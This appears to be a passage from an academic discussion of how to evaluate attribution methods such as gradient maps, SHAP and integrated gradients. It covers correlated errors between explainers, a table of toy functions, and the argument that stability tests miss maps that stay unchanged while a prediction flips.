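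Explainers that share gradients do poorly on the requirement that their errors differ, since a common logit term, for instance, affects them all. ART's gains for integrated gradients and GradSHAP matter to people who use those methods, but they are weak evidence against masking. The high correlations between gradient-based explainers in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence for the same reason. A gain in integrated gradients still shows that something improved along the integration path.

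Even an explainer that uses no gradients is independent only if it would not fail for the same reason. The table applies four checks to the toy cases above and to a linear function unrelated to the classes.

| Function and explained output | Gradient map near the data | SHAP on the same output | Gradient of the log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature step, probability | stable | unstable | stable | high |
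| Kink with a large common term, logit | stable | stable | unstable | unchanged by the term |
| Half the squared length, logit | stable | stable | depends on the other classes | can be high |
| Linear but unrelated to the classes, logit | stable | stable | stable | at chance |

SHAP detects only the step. Changing the output reveals the common term, and measuring accuracy reveals the useless linear function. No measure of stability will reveal the problem in the third row, so someone has to ask what the map shows.

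Schuster and Boge ask each explainer, taken on its own, to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Stability tests check only the first requirement. Mehrpanah and colleagues' attack is allowed to change the predicted class almost freely, so an attribution map that stayed the same while the prediction flipped would count as perfectly stable. Schuster and Boge point out that such a map would conceal the network's weakness. A stability test could include pairs of nearly identical images that the network classifies differently and check that their maps differ.
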